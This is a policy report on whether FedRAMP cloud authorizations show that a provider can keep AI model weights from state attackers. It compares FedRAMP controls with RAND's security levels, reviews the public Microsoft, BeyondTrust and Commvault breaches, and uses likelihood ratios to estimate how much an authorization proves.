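| Hardware | A tamper-protection programme; signed code | Chips that keep their memory hidden from the host computer | Tamper protection for an AI chip's computing cores |
| Bulk copying | Measures to prevent data theft, and tests of them | Hardware that lets data travel in only one direction | A cap on outgoing data based on the model's size |

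Phishing-resistant login helps protect against fake login pages, but it helps much less against an attacker who takes over an administrator's laptop and waits for them to log in. FedRAMP's *Access Control* requires providers at Classes C and D to monitor accounts for unusual use. At Class D, they must also enforce conditions on how certain accounts can be used, which could include limiting their use to certain hours. These measures can help detect a careless attacker, but may miss one who copies the administrator's habits.

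The catalogue has a stronger safeguard, AC-03(02), which requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. A thief who controlled one administrator's laptop would then also have to control a second administrator's laptop or persuade that administrator to approve copying the weights. The SL5 draft applies the control to operations on weights and on the keys that protect them, but FedRAMP doesn't require it at any class.

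Unreported flaws, or zero-days, are a bigger problem for FedRAMP's approach, because scanners and repair deadlines only deal with reported flaws. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, software that secures much of the internet's traffic. People reported 21 serious flaws in it over nine years, and attackers often know about such flaws long before anyone reports them. RAND therefore expects a capable attacker to have several unreported flaws ready at any time.

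The usual answer is to make the attacker break through several defences that don't share the same weaknesses. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through two independent layers is 0.2², or 4%, and the chance of getting through four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if all four layers run on the same operating system and the attacker can exploit a flaw in it, the other three may add no protection. A provider authorized at FedRAMP High has many safeguards, but FedRAMP doesn't require it to show that they would fail independently.

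### Employees, contractors and their nationalities

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. A state can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. FedRAMP requires insider-threat training at every level, according to a list by the compliance company Cloudaware. It also requires providers to screen staff before giving them access.

FedRAMP doesn't require providers to run an insider-threat programme, which would combine information from the security, personnel and legal departments to spot warning signs. That control, PM-12, is in the programme management family, which FedRAMP left to the agencies. This makes sense for most of the family, but an agency's insider-threat programme watches the agency's own staff, so nobody has to run one for the provider's engineers.

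FedRAMP's rules on nationality mostly require disclosure. Under its Rev5 guidance, a provider must document any nationality requirements for each type of account, or state that it has none. A provider that lets people in any country administer its service can comply by documenting that. The rules for maintenance workers are stricter. Those who aren't US citizens or lack the necessary clearance must work under supervision. At Class D, the provider must also wipe or disconnect the system's storage before these workers start, or use another safeguard if it can't.

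The SL5 draft goes much further, with five levels of vetting. People at the top level, who can work directly with the weights, are interviewed, intensively monitored and checked again every 13 months. Nobody may be alone in the rooms where the weights are. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help, because it can't investigate them the way a government can. A determined intelligence service might still get someone through the vetting.

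### Suppliers, buildings and chips

The High baseline includes several controls on suppliers, and the provider's own assessor can check that the provider reviews its suppliers. It doesn't include SR-03(03), which requires a company to pass its security terms on to its suppliers' suppliers. An attacker who can't break into a provider may still be able to break into a small firm that writes one component of the provider's software.

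Against ordinary threats, FedRAMP's strongest requirements are those for buildings, but they don't address some methods that only states are likely to use. For example, computers give off faint radio signals, and a spy with the right equipment may be able to recover information from those signals. The SL5 draft would put weights in rooms built to the standards for US intelligence facilities, with shielded walls and no wireless devices. It is uncertain whether this is worth the cost, because RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks are, and a state may have an easier way in, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of the device it is plugged into.

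Hardware is the hardest of the seven for a provider to fix alone, because chip designers must add many of the protections years before a chip goes on sale. FedRAMP High requires a tamper-protection programme, but a provider can base one on protecting its servers' cases and shipping boxes. The SL5 draft calls for protection inside the AI chip, where the weights have to be readable while the model runs.

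### Protections made for weights

Most controls protect any kind of information, but weights are unusually large, which makes another kind of defence possible. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage, while a model's answers are mostly short pieces of text. A provider can therefore limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still let the answers out.

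Suppose a model takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in 27 minutes. Suppose also that the service produces 100,000 words a second, which is about 600,000 bytes, and the provider installs hardware that limits outgoing data to that rate. Copying the model would then take about 39 days, even if the thief used the whole connection and no customer received an answer. If the thief used only a tenth of the connection to avoid notice, it would take more than a year.

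The cap works only if the model is much larger than its legitimate output, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If the same model wrote ten million words a second for a popular service through one connection, the cap would have to be 100 times higher, and a thief using all of it could copy the weights in about nine hours. The thief might also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would do little against theft and badly disrupt normal work.

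FedRAMP's closest requirement is SC-07(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which means stopping anyone from taking data out without permission. According to myctrl.tools' *System and Communications Protection*, FedRAMP requires it at High but not at Moderate (Class C). FedRAMP's 2026 rules removed only the POA&M control from the High list, so SC-07(10) should still apply. The provider must also run exfiltration tests, but the control leaves the frequency blank, as ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows. The control doesn't require a hardware cap on outgoing data, so a provider could instead use software that searches outgoing messages for agency records, and that software might not recognize a piece of a model.

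The next table lists protections that RAND recommends specifically for weights, with the level at which each first appears.

| Protection | RAND level | Does FedRAMP High require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and limiting copies of the weights | SL2 | No, but the provider must record where it keeps the information it selects |
| Central storage on dedicated machines | SL3 | No |
| Tools that prevent staff from copying weights | SL3 | No |
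| Hardware cap on outgoing data | SL4 | No |
| Encryption while the model is running | SL4 | No |
| Regular attempts to steal the weights | SL4 | Partly, through general exfiltration tests |
| Storage cut off from every outside network, except for production use | SL5 | No |

Keeping few copies is probably the cheapest of these measures, but one of the SL5 draft's authors said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Control CM-12 requires a FedRAMP provider to document where it keeps certain information and who can reach it. This would be a good start if the provider chose to include weights, but FedRAMP tells it to follow the scope rules, which centre on agency data. Documenting the copies also wouldn't reduce their number.

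Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because a computer has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing would fill this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, so an intruder who controlled the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

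Confidential computing had improved by March 2026 but still had gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protected memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't try to defend them against someone with physical access. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract the weights gradually. FedRAMP doesn't require confidential computing for the most sensitive services. It could require the technology in its present form for them, though it can hardly require every provider to buy protection that nobody sells yet.

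### What the government adds for its own secrets

The US government supplements its ordinary baselines with further requirements to counter the most capable attackers. In 2021 NIST published SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, for contractors that hold sensitive government information on their own systems. NIST wrote it to counter "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying over a long period and adapt to the defences they meet. Agencies can apply it to information connected with a critical programme or a high-value asset.

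SP 800-172 contains 35 requirements, which supplement a basic set, SP 800-171. They are based on the assumption that the attacker will sometimes get in, so many of them are meant to limit the damage. For example, they include approval by two people for critical operations, active searches for intruders that the usual alarms have missed, and a mix of technologies to stop malicious code from spreading. The Defense Department requires 24 of the 35 for the highest level of CMMC, its certification scheme for contractors.

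The comparison with FedRAMP High is indirect. NIST derived the basic set from its Moderate baseline, so the High list may already include some of what SP 800-172 adds. SP 800-172 also covers contractors' own systems rather than cloud services. But the High list doesn't include two-person approval, and NIST evidently thought ordinary requirements needed a supplement when the attacker was a state.

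RAND includes the CMMC Level 3 measures in its SL3 benchmark, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. For SL5, it recommends protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held intelligence. Few people would suggest putting that intelligence on a commercial cloud because the cloud had a FedRAMP High authorization. If a model's weights are as valuable to a rival state, the same caution should apply.

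### What High does for a defender

Most thefts don't need a billion-dollar operation, and a provider that doesn't meet High may be vulnerable to much simpler attacks. It might let administrators log in with only a password, leave old software unpatched or keep no record of who opened which file. RAND's experts independently stressed that well-implemented basics are essential, because a security team can't add advanced protections to a network it doesn't control or understand. An organization that has actually implemented 409 controls has most of those basics for the systems in scope.

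FedRAMP High is also stricter than the NIST High baseline it starts from. NIST's baseline has 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, so FedRAMP added about 40, including the control on preventing exfiltration. The SL5 Task Force chose to build on this system instead of inventing another, partly because organizations with strong security already use it. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

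These controls make theft harder even for a state. Suppose a theft takes four steps, such as getting a password, reaching the internal network, finding the weights and copying them out. If the attacker has an 80% chance of success at each step, the attempt succeeds 41% of the time. If better security cuts each chance to 50%, it succeeds about 6% of the time. Each failed attempt may also reveal the attacker's methods or use up a valuable unpublished flaw.

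But a state can keep trying. If each attempt has about a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 48%. That is much lower than the first provider's figure, which would be over 99%, but still too high for anyone to be comfortable with. RAND also notes that a state has already paid for its hackers, tools and stolen access, so one more attack costs it much less than an outsider would guess. Doubling the cost of an attack may therefore stop a criminal who wants a profit without stopping a government that wants the model.

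No official source translates FedRAMP High into RAND's levels. Judging by the measures in each, a service that actually meets High probably has most of SL2, along with parts of SL3 and SL4. It might still fall short of SL3 because it lacks an insider-threat programme, central storage of the weights and tools that prevent staff from copying them. If so, the authorization supports a claim that the provider can resist many professional criminals, but it is weak evidence that the provider can resist OC4 operations and almost no evidence that it can resist OC5. These conclusions apply only to copies of the weights on the systems the assessor examined.

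### The planned 20x Class D

Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* notes that providers can currently get Class D only through the Rev5 agency path. FedRAMP plans to add a more demanding version through 20x. In its first proposal, RFC-0033, it predicted that the new class would give "a greater level of assurance" than the current Rev5 Class D, and that few commercial services would make the necessary investment. FedRAMP's *RFC-0034 Technical Advisory Group Changes* describes the pilot's goal as "drastically increasing the top level of assurance" while taking less time and money. At least three agencies would use pilot packages to authorize a service before the pilot ended.

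A second proposal, RFC-0036, contains detailed requirements for the pilot. It is more lenient than the first on some points, judging by Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Update* (2026), a summary by a company that sells compliance services.

| Subject | RFC-0033 | RFC-0036 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier certification | Six months at 20x Class C without corrective action, waived for the pilot | The same, with some exemptions |
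| Underlying cloud | Must be Class D | May be Class C or D, with rules for self-hosted services to follow |
| Outside services | Must be certified at Class B, C or D | Should be certified if likely to handle agency data |
| Foreign ownership | A new set of Key Security Indicators | Provider tracks it; agencies decide whether it is acceptable |

The rules on foreign ownership are the most relevant to a state attacker. A government that owns all or part of a company, or otherwise controls it, may be able to demand access or put its own people in important jobs. If providers had to track such ties, a customer could ask about them before handing over weights. But FedRAMP would leave each agency to decide what is acceptable, so a certificate wouldn't mean a provider was free of foreign influence. The rules also wouldn't help against hackers or bribed employees.

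The other proposed additions deal mainly with evidence. Providers would help agencies more with reviewing packages, supply machine-readable evidence, and meet new indicators for automation and availability. Agencies could then find out sooner if a safeguard stopped working. Neither RFC-0033 nor Lazarus Alliance's summary of RFC-0036 mentions two-person approval, caps on outgoing data, or encryption while a model is running. Even if FedRAMP is right that the new Class D will provide more assurance than the old one, the weights might still be about as easy for a determined thief to steal.

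FedRAMP was still working on the requirements at the end of November 2026. It had delayed the pilot until January 2027, which made the original March deadline for final packages obsolete. It expected to announce new dates by mid-December. Candidates need a full Class C certification from the 20x route, such as Perplexity's. OpenAI's certificate from the earlier pilot doesn't qualify.

The delay could also leave providers with no way to apply for a new Class D certificate if FedRAMP doesn't open 20x Class D to everyone by 11 June 2027, when it stops taking new Rev5 applications. This phase of 20x will last until at least that month. A developer that needs stronger protection before then can write it into its contract with the host, starting with two-person approval for any copy of the weights and a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines holding them.

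## How have authorized services fared against state attackers?

State hackers have repeatedly broken into companies with FedRAMP-authorized products. FedRAMP's Marketplace lists individual products, such as "Azure Government" and "BeyondTrust Identity Security for Government", rather than companies, so an intrusion counts against an authorization only if the attackers got into a system within its scope.

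Enough is public about three intrusions to make a reasonable judgement on this point.

| Company | Attacker | Its authorized service | What the attackers entered | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Russian foreign intelligence | Azure and other clouds | An old test account, then staff email | Almost certainly not |
| BeyondTrust | Chinese state hackers | Remote access for government, Moderate (Class C) | The commercial remote-support service | No, according to the company |
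| Commvault | State hackers, reportedly Chinese | Backup for government, High (Class D) | A backup service on ordinary Azure | Probably not |

### Microsoft's old test account

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft (2024) detected an intrusion into its corporate systems that had begun in late November. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes how the group got in:

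1. It guessed the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication. It tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, sending the attempts through home internet connections so that they looked ordinary.
2. From there it took over an old test application that still had high-level permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. It created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give them access to mailboxes.
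4. It copied emails and attachments from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

Microsoft does not mention FedRAMP in either of its reports. But the test account was not part of any live service, and the mailboxes belonged to Microsoft's own staff. Under the 2021 boundary guidance, such systems were outside the authorization unless they held federal data or sensitive metadata. Some of the emails may have contained agency information, so an outsider can't be completely sure that the mailboxes were outside it.

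An assessor could have caught both weaknesses if these systems had been in scope. Listing every account and trying to log in with only a password would have exposed the first, and reviewing each application's permissions would have exposed the second. Reading the current policy would not have been enough, because Microsoft said it would require multi-factor authentication for the same account if set up today, but nobody had applied it to the old one. Control AC-07, which limits failed logins, wouldn't have helped much either, because the group made few enough attempts to avoid locking the accounts.

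The attackers succeeded with a guessed password because they found a place where nobody was applying ordinary controls, so this intrusion is poor evidence that FedRAMP's controls are too weak to stop a state. An AI developer could be exposed in the same way if a forgotten research account still has access to the storage holding its weights. As of January 2024, with its investigation still under way, Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had reached customer environments or AI systems.

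### BeyondTrust and the Treasury

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control other people's computers remotely. The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) reported that BeyondTrust told it on 8 December 2024 that hackers had obtained a key to the company's remote-support service. The hackers used the key to get into Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state group. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BeyondTrust found 17 affected customers. The Treasury was the only federal agency among them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says Treasury was the only US agency breached via BeyondTrust*.

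BeyondTrust (2024) had announced a Moderate authorization for its remote-access products, including Remote Support, in April 2024, and FedRAMP dates the certification to 17 April. The incident therefore appears at first to be the failure of an authorized service. National Law Review's *Looking Beyond FedRAMP* (2025) presented it as an example of how organizations that meet strict standards can still fall victim to skilled attackers.

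But the hackers had entered a different version of the product. A BeyondTrust spokesperson said the compromised service was a commercial one, not the similar-sounding tool in FedRAMP's Marketplace, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers request briefing from Treasury secretary on Chinese hack* (2025). GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reported that the attack did not affect the company's FedRAMP systems. Both reports rely on BeyondTrust, which had an interest in protecting its government business. They are still fairly believable, since the Treasury could easily have corrected a false statement about which product it used.

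The Treasury was therefore using an unauthorized version more than seven months after an authorized one became available. Other agencies may have done the same. BeyondTrust said in April 2024 that more than 200 federal agencies used its remote-access tools, but the Marketplace listed only nine authorizations for the government service in 2026. Some of the other agencies probably run the software on their own servers, which FedRAMP doesn't cover.

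According to GBHackers, the attackers first exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach a system in BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud account. There they found an API key, a secret that lets one program send commands to another, and used it to reset passwords in customers' copies of the remote-support service. Investigators also found two previously unknown flaws in BeyondTrust's own products, and the attackers had exploited at least one of them.

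Scanners would have missed these unreported flaws, but an assessor could have asked why a system reachable from the internet held a key that could reset passwords for so many customers. In Federal News Network's *Treasury hack*, Jason Weiss, an executive at the software company Second Front Systems, says compliance programmes such as FedRAMP don't typically address the security of these connections between pieces of software. The least-privilege control gives assessors grounds to ask the question, but they decide whether to trace everything each key gives access to.

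The two flaws in BeyondTrust's products affected both of the tools in its authorized service, so the government version may well have contained them too. If it did, the government customers were protected at least partly because their systems were separate and the stolen key didn't work on them. This is the most encouraging evidence for authorized services in the three cases.

Separating the government and commercial versions of a chat service protects model weights much less than it protects customer data, because both versions often run the same model.

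### Commvault's warning from its cloud host

Commvault sells backup services, including Metallic, for Microsoft 365 customers. On 20 February 2025 Microsoft told the company about unauthorized activity in the part of the Azure cloud that Commvault rented, according to Commvault's *Notice* (2025). The attackers may have taken "application secrets" (passwords that programs use) that Commvault stored for its customers. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) explains that these secrets gave access to customers' own Microsoft 365 systems.

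Commvault attributed the attack to an unnamed state and said it affected a small number of customers but exposed none of their backup data. An anonymous source told Defense One (*‘Silk Typhoon’ hackers breached US corporate-cloud provider, person familiar says*, 2025) that the attackers were Silk Typhoon, the Chinese group also linked to the Treasury intrusion.

By then, Commvault had held a FedRAMP High authorization for nine months, since 16 May 2024 according to FedRAMP. However, the authorization covers Commvault Cloud for Government, which is built on Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for public bodies. CISA says the breached service was in Azure and doesn't mention the government version. The attackers were therefore probably outside the authorized system, but the evidence is weaker than for BeyondTrust because it rests on the names of the two clouds rather than a direct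 statement.

The attackers again probably got in through a flaw that nobody had reported. The security firm CrowdStrike said Silk Typhoon had used unknown flaws in Commvault and Citrix products to enter software providers' cloud systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA suspected a wider campaign against cloud applications with default settings and more permissions than usual. An assessor can find both weaknesses, and fixing them limits what an attacker gains from an unknown flaw.

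CISA also advised customers to replace their secrets at least every 30 days if they could. A secret stolen at a random point in a 30-day cycle would work for 15 days on average and 30 at most. This wouldn't protect weights that a thief could copy in an afternoon. CISA's advice to accept an application's login only from approved network addresses would help more, because the secret wouldn't work from the thief's own computer.

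Microsoft, not Commvault, noticed the intruder. A developer that rents space from a large cloud company may also benefit from its host's security team, but it shouldn't count on this, because a host can't always tell an intruder's download of a model from an employee's.

### Secrets that belong to software

In 2023, China-linked hackers also broke into an authorized service, using a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to get into senior US officials' email in the company's government cloud. Anyone with a signing key can forge tokens, the digital passes that a service issues after a successful login. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and concluded that compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", as quoted by Federal News Network.

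If the board was right, a provider could meet every requirement and still handle its most powerful keys badly. This is the clearest evidence in these cases that full compliance can leave a weakness open. But it comes from an investigation of one intrusion, so it doesn't show how many such weaknesses exist or how often attackers use them.

All four intrusions involved a secret or permission that belonged to software rather than a person. Midnight Blizzard took over an application, the BeyondTrust attackers stole an API key, the Commvault attackers apparently took application secrets, and the 2023 attackers had a signing key. FedRAMP's requirement for phishing-resistant login protects administrators' accounts, but when a program logs in, no person is there to touch a hardware key. Model weights are exposed to this kind of attack because programs load them onto servers all day without a person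 approving each transfer. A developer should ask its host which programs can read the weights, where each one keeps its secret, and how soon that secret expires.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

In the three main cases, the attackers apparently got into systems outside the authorization. This pattern would be likely even if authorized systems were no harder to break into than others. If an authorized service made up 5% of a typical provider's systems and attackers chose their way in at random, the chance that three intrusions would all start outside it would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

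No one outside the hacking agencies knows how many attempts failed. Three successes would be a 30% success rate if there were ten attempts, but 0.1% if there were 3,000. Providers see some failed attempts, but they can't always tell whether the attacker was a state or a criminal, and an attacker who studies a service and gives up may leave no trace.

Some successful thefts also go unnoticed, at least for a long time. Russian hackers moved through federal systems for much of 2020 before the government noticed, according to ProPublica. In the Cisco campaign that prompted FedRAMP's warning to providers in September 2025, the attackers had been able to alter the devices' built-in memory since at least 2024, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025). The theft of model weights may be even harder to notice than the theft of a secret, because the original file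 stays in place and the thief can run the copy in private.

Comparing certified and uncertified companies would avoid some of these problems, but could easily give the wrong answer. Certified services hold government data and often have many customers, so states have more reason to attack them. Suppose a state attacks each certified company ten times a year, with a 2% chance of success each time, and each uncertified company once, with a 10% chance. Each year, the state would breach about 18% of the certified companies and 10% of the others. Certification would look harmful even though each attack on a certified company was a fifth as likely to succeed.

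Differences in detection can have the same effect. If 10% of both groups suffer a breach, but certified companies notice 80% of breaches and the others notice 40%, the known rates will be 8% and 4%. The comparison can also be biased in the other direction, because companies that can afford certification may already have had better security and would then suffer fewer breaches even if certification had changed nothing.

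There are also too few certified AI services for a clean record to show that their risk is low. Suppose five of them each go a year without a known theft of weights. Even if they would have noticed every theft, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 45% a year for each service, since five services with that risk would all go a year without a theft about one time in 20. If they would notice only half of thefts, the risk could be as high as 90%.

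Researchers could learn more by attacking the services with the providers' permission. They could match certified and uncertified providers by size and by the value of what they store, then give the same red team the same number of weeks to try to copy a dummy model file from each. They would record how often the team succeeded and how often the provider noticed, so they would have a known number of attempts and a full count of successes. The red team would probably succeed less often than a state would, but the difference between the two groups of providers would show what certification adds far better than any list of past intrusions.

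## How far should an authorization change a judgement about weight security?

Until someone runs such an experiment, a customer has to reason from a FedRAMP authorization to the safety of the weights. Five premises must all hold for the authorization to support the conclusion that a state attacker couldn't steal them.

### Five premises

| Premise | Rating | Main doubt | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
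| The assessment covered the systems that hold the weights | Weak | Scope follows agency data, and the provider sets it | Servers that answer agency queries hold the weights and must be in scope |
| The requirements address the attacker | Weak for a state, strong for most criminals | High (Class D) omits most protections made for weights | States often get in through ordinary weaknesses |
| The assessment would have revealed a failure | Unknown | Nobody has retested assessors' work | Packages do record serious risks |
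| A failure would have blocked approval | Weak | FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts | Few providers have Microsoft's leverage |
| The result still holds today | Unknown | Services change between assessments | Providers must keep scanning and reporting |

The reply on scope is correct, but a thief can choose which copy of the weights to steal. The premise is strong only when the customer cares about one particular copy and can see in the authorization package where that copy is stored. This may be true for a developer renting space from a certified host, but not for someone asking whether a developer protects all its copies.

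Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by guessing a password, which supports the reply about ordinary weaknesses. A provider that applied FedRAMP's controls everywhere would have closed that route. But a state that finds an easy route closed can put more resources into a harder one, so the reply is a better argument that the controls make weights harder to steal than that they make weights safe from a state.

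The quality of assessments is unknown, but it has not been shown to be weak. Defense Department auditors found that packages listed risks which officials had never read, so assessors do report some problems, though nobody knows what share of problems they report.

The reply about Microsoft's leverage is less reassuring for weights than for most data, because the companies most likely to host a frontier model are large cloud providers that agencies already depend on.

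A reader can often determine whether the result still holds for a particular service by checking the date of the last assessment, the Marketplace's history log and the reports on later changes.

All five premises must hold, so the argument can be no stronger than its weakest premise. Suppose a customer assigns these invented probabilities, each assuming that the earlier premises hold: 70% for scope, 10% for requirements that would stop a state, 80% for an assessment that would reveal failure, 80% for a failure blocking approval, and 90% for a result that still holds. The probability that all five hold is their product, about 4%, and it could not exceed 10% even if the other four were certain. If the attacker is an ordinary criminal and the second figure is 90%, the product is about 36%, and confirming the scope raises it to 52%.

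These totals are the chance that the argument works. The weights could be safe even if the argument fails, because a provider might have excellent protections that FedRAMP doesn't cover. To estimate how safe the weights are, the customer has to combine the authorization with whatever else it knows about the provider.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it is equally likely either way.

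To use the ratio, turn the starting probability (the prior) into odds, multiply, and turn the result back into a probability (the posterior):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(authorization if the claim is true) ÷ P(authorization if the claim is false)

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose that 60% of providers have basic safeguards, such as multi-factor login and prompt repairs, and that half of those providers have an authorization but only 5% of the others do. An authorization is then 10 times as likely at a provider with the safeguards as at one without them. The prior odds that a provider has the safeguards are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 10 gives posterior odds of 15, or a probability of about 94%.

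Counting providers gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 providers, 600 have the basic safeguards, and 300 of those are authorized. Of the 400 without the safeguards, 20 are authorized. So 300 of the 320 authorized providers, or 94%, have the safeguards.

Authorization is much more common among large providers that sell to the government. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 such providers, or 5%, could stop a state attacker, and that 90% of those 50 are authorized, as are half of the other 950. The likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 50%, or 1.8. The authorized group contains 45 providers that could stop a state attacker and 475 that couldn't, so the probability that an authorized provider could stop one is about 9%.

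An authorization is therefore good evidence that a provider has basic safeguards, but poor evidence that it could stop a state from stealing model weights. A provider without basic safeguards has to get past an assessor to be authorized. One that has them but couldn't stop a state can pass honestly, because FedRAMP doesn't require most of the protections the provider lacks.

The next table changes one input at a time.

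| Claim | Prior | Authorized if true | Authorized if false | Ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has basic safeguards | 60% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 94% |
| Lower prior | 30% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 81% |
| More good providers authorized | 60% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 96% |
| More bad providers authorized | 60% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 79% |
| Could stop a state attacker | 5% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| Lower prior | 1% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 2% |
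| Higher prior | 20% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| All good providers authorized | 5% | 100% | 50% | 2 | 10% |
| Fewer bad providers authorized | 5% | 90% | 25% | 3.6 | 16% |

The share of good providers with an authorization hardly matters here. Raising it from 50% to 90% moves the first posterior by two or three points. The share of bad providers with one matters much more, and so does the prior, especially for the state attacker.

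The share of providers without basic safeguards that still get authorized depends mainly on how careful assessors and FedRAMP's reviewers are. Retesting a random sample of services would show whether this share is closer to 5% or 20%. Among providers that couldn't stop a state attacker, the share that get authorized would stay high even with perfect assessors, because FedRAMP's requirements leave out two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Only stricter requirements would make an authorization much more informative about protection against states.

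In the same example, a customer would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to move from 5% to 50%. The authorization has a ratio of 1.8, so the other evidence would need a ratio of about 10.6. Suppose a red team tries for two months to copy a dummy model file and fails. If the red team would fail 95% of the time at a provider that could stop a state, and 40% of the time at one that couldn't, the ratio is about 2.4. Together with the authorization, this result raises the probability to only 18%. The customer would need several different kinds of evidence to reach 50%, and would probably never become certain.

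### A provider without an authorization

In the first example, 50% of providers with basic safeguards lack an authorization, as do 95% of providers without those safeguards. The ratio for lacking one is 50 ÷ 95, or about 0.53, so learning that a provider has no authorization lowers the probability that it has basic safeguards from 60% to 44%. But that calculation is only right for someone who doesn't know why the provider lacks an authorization.

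A provider that never applied would lack an authorization however good or bad its security was. The ratio is then close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 60%. Many companies have no reason to apply, because they have no government customers or keep their models on private machines that they don't offer as a cloud service. Others have been waiting for a suitable route. Will reported in November 2026 that Perplexity was the first company to get a full 20x certificate at Class C, so a few weeks earlier no AI developer had one.

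A decision not to apply can be weak evidence of poor security, because a company that knows its security is poor may avoid an assessment. If a company's government customers are asking for an authorization and it still doesn't apply, it's reasonable to ask why.

A failed application is much stronger evidence. Suppose 90% of applicants with basic safeguards succeed, compared with 10% of those without. The likelihood ratio for a failed application is then 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.11, and the probability of basic safeguards falls from 60% to 14%. Delays and withdrawals are harder to interpret, since the company may have lost its sponsor or run out of money. A customer should therefore ask whether the provider has ever applied, and what happened.

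### Two certificates, one cloud

When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two independent certificates with a ratio of 10 each would have a combined ratio of 100, which would raise a prior of 60% to more than 99%.

Suppose two AI developers rent from the same FedRAMP-authorized cloud, and a customer wants to know whether the cloud's key storage is sound. Both developers inherited that safeguard, so both of their authorizations depend on the same examination by the cloud's assessor. If the customer starts at 60% and that examination has a likelihood ratio of 10, the first authorization raises the probability that the key storage is sound to 94%, and the second adds nothing. A customer who multiplied the two ratios would put the chance that it is unsound at 0.7%, when it should be about 6%.

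The certificates do give separate evidence about what each developer did for itself, such as deciding which employees can use the keys. Even this evidence may not be fully independent. If one firm assessed both developers, it may have overlooked the same kind of mistake in both. FedRAMP's reviewers may also have been equally rushed both times.

### What the package adds to the label

The label gives a class, a route and a date. The certification package can show whether some of the five premises hold for a particular service.

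Suppose a customer is 94% sure that systems inside an authorized scope have basic safeguards, and 60% sure about systems outside it. If there is an even chance that the storage holding the weights is in scope, the customer should be about 77% sure that it has them. Reading the scope document raises that figure to 94% or lowers it to 60%. Either result is more useful than 77%, because the customer then knows whether to ask another source for evidence about that storage.

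| Part of the package | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Scope and information flows | The storage that holds the weights, and every connection out of it |
| Outside services | Whether another company runs the model, and what limits the harm if that company fails |
| Assessor's summary | Tests of the weight storage, and any claims the assessor couldn't confirm |
| Open weaknesses | Flaws that the provider has accepted or left overdue |
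| FedRAMP's certification report | Conditions and doubts that FedRAMP recorded |
| Penetration-test results | Whether the testers tried to reach the management systems, and how far they got |

The information-flow map deserves the most attention because it shows the security category of each resource in scope, which the certificate doesn't. FedRAMP requires the provider to document these categories along with the information flows, and lets different resources have different categories. A provider could therefore put its weight storage in scope but give it a lower category than the database of agency prompts.

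The assessor's summary should also cover what FedRAMP calls the "risks or limits" that matter to a customer. Even a vague summary is useful, but if it says that access controls "work as intended" without naming the accounts tested, the reader learns little more than they knew from the label.

FedRAMP itself writes the certification report, which is the only document in the package that doesn't come from the provider or its assessor. According to FedRAMP's definitions, it typically produces a report after its first assessment of a service on the programme path, and can produce one for any service at any time, for example during corrective action. The provider must then include the report in the package. Many older services were authorized through an agency and may not have one, but they may have a cover report like the one attached to GCC High's approval.

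### Who may read it

Agencies have the best access to assessment material. Control CA-02 in the FedRAMP guidance for Rev5 directs the provider to give assessment results to FedRAMP and its agency customers. FedRAMP says potential agency customers and other cloud providers should see certification material in most cases, but doesn't require this, because a provider "may choose who they wish to do business with". Private customers need the provider's consent and will usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

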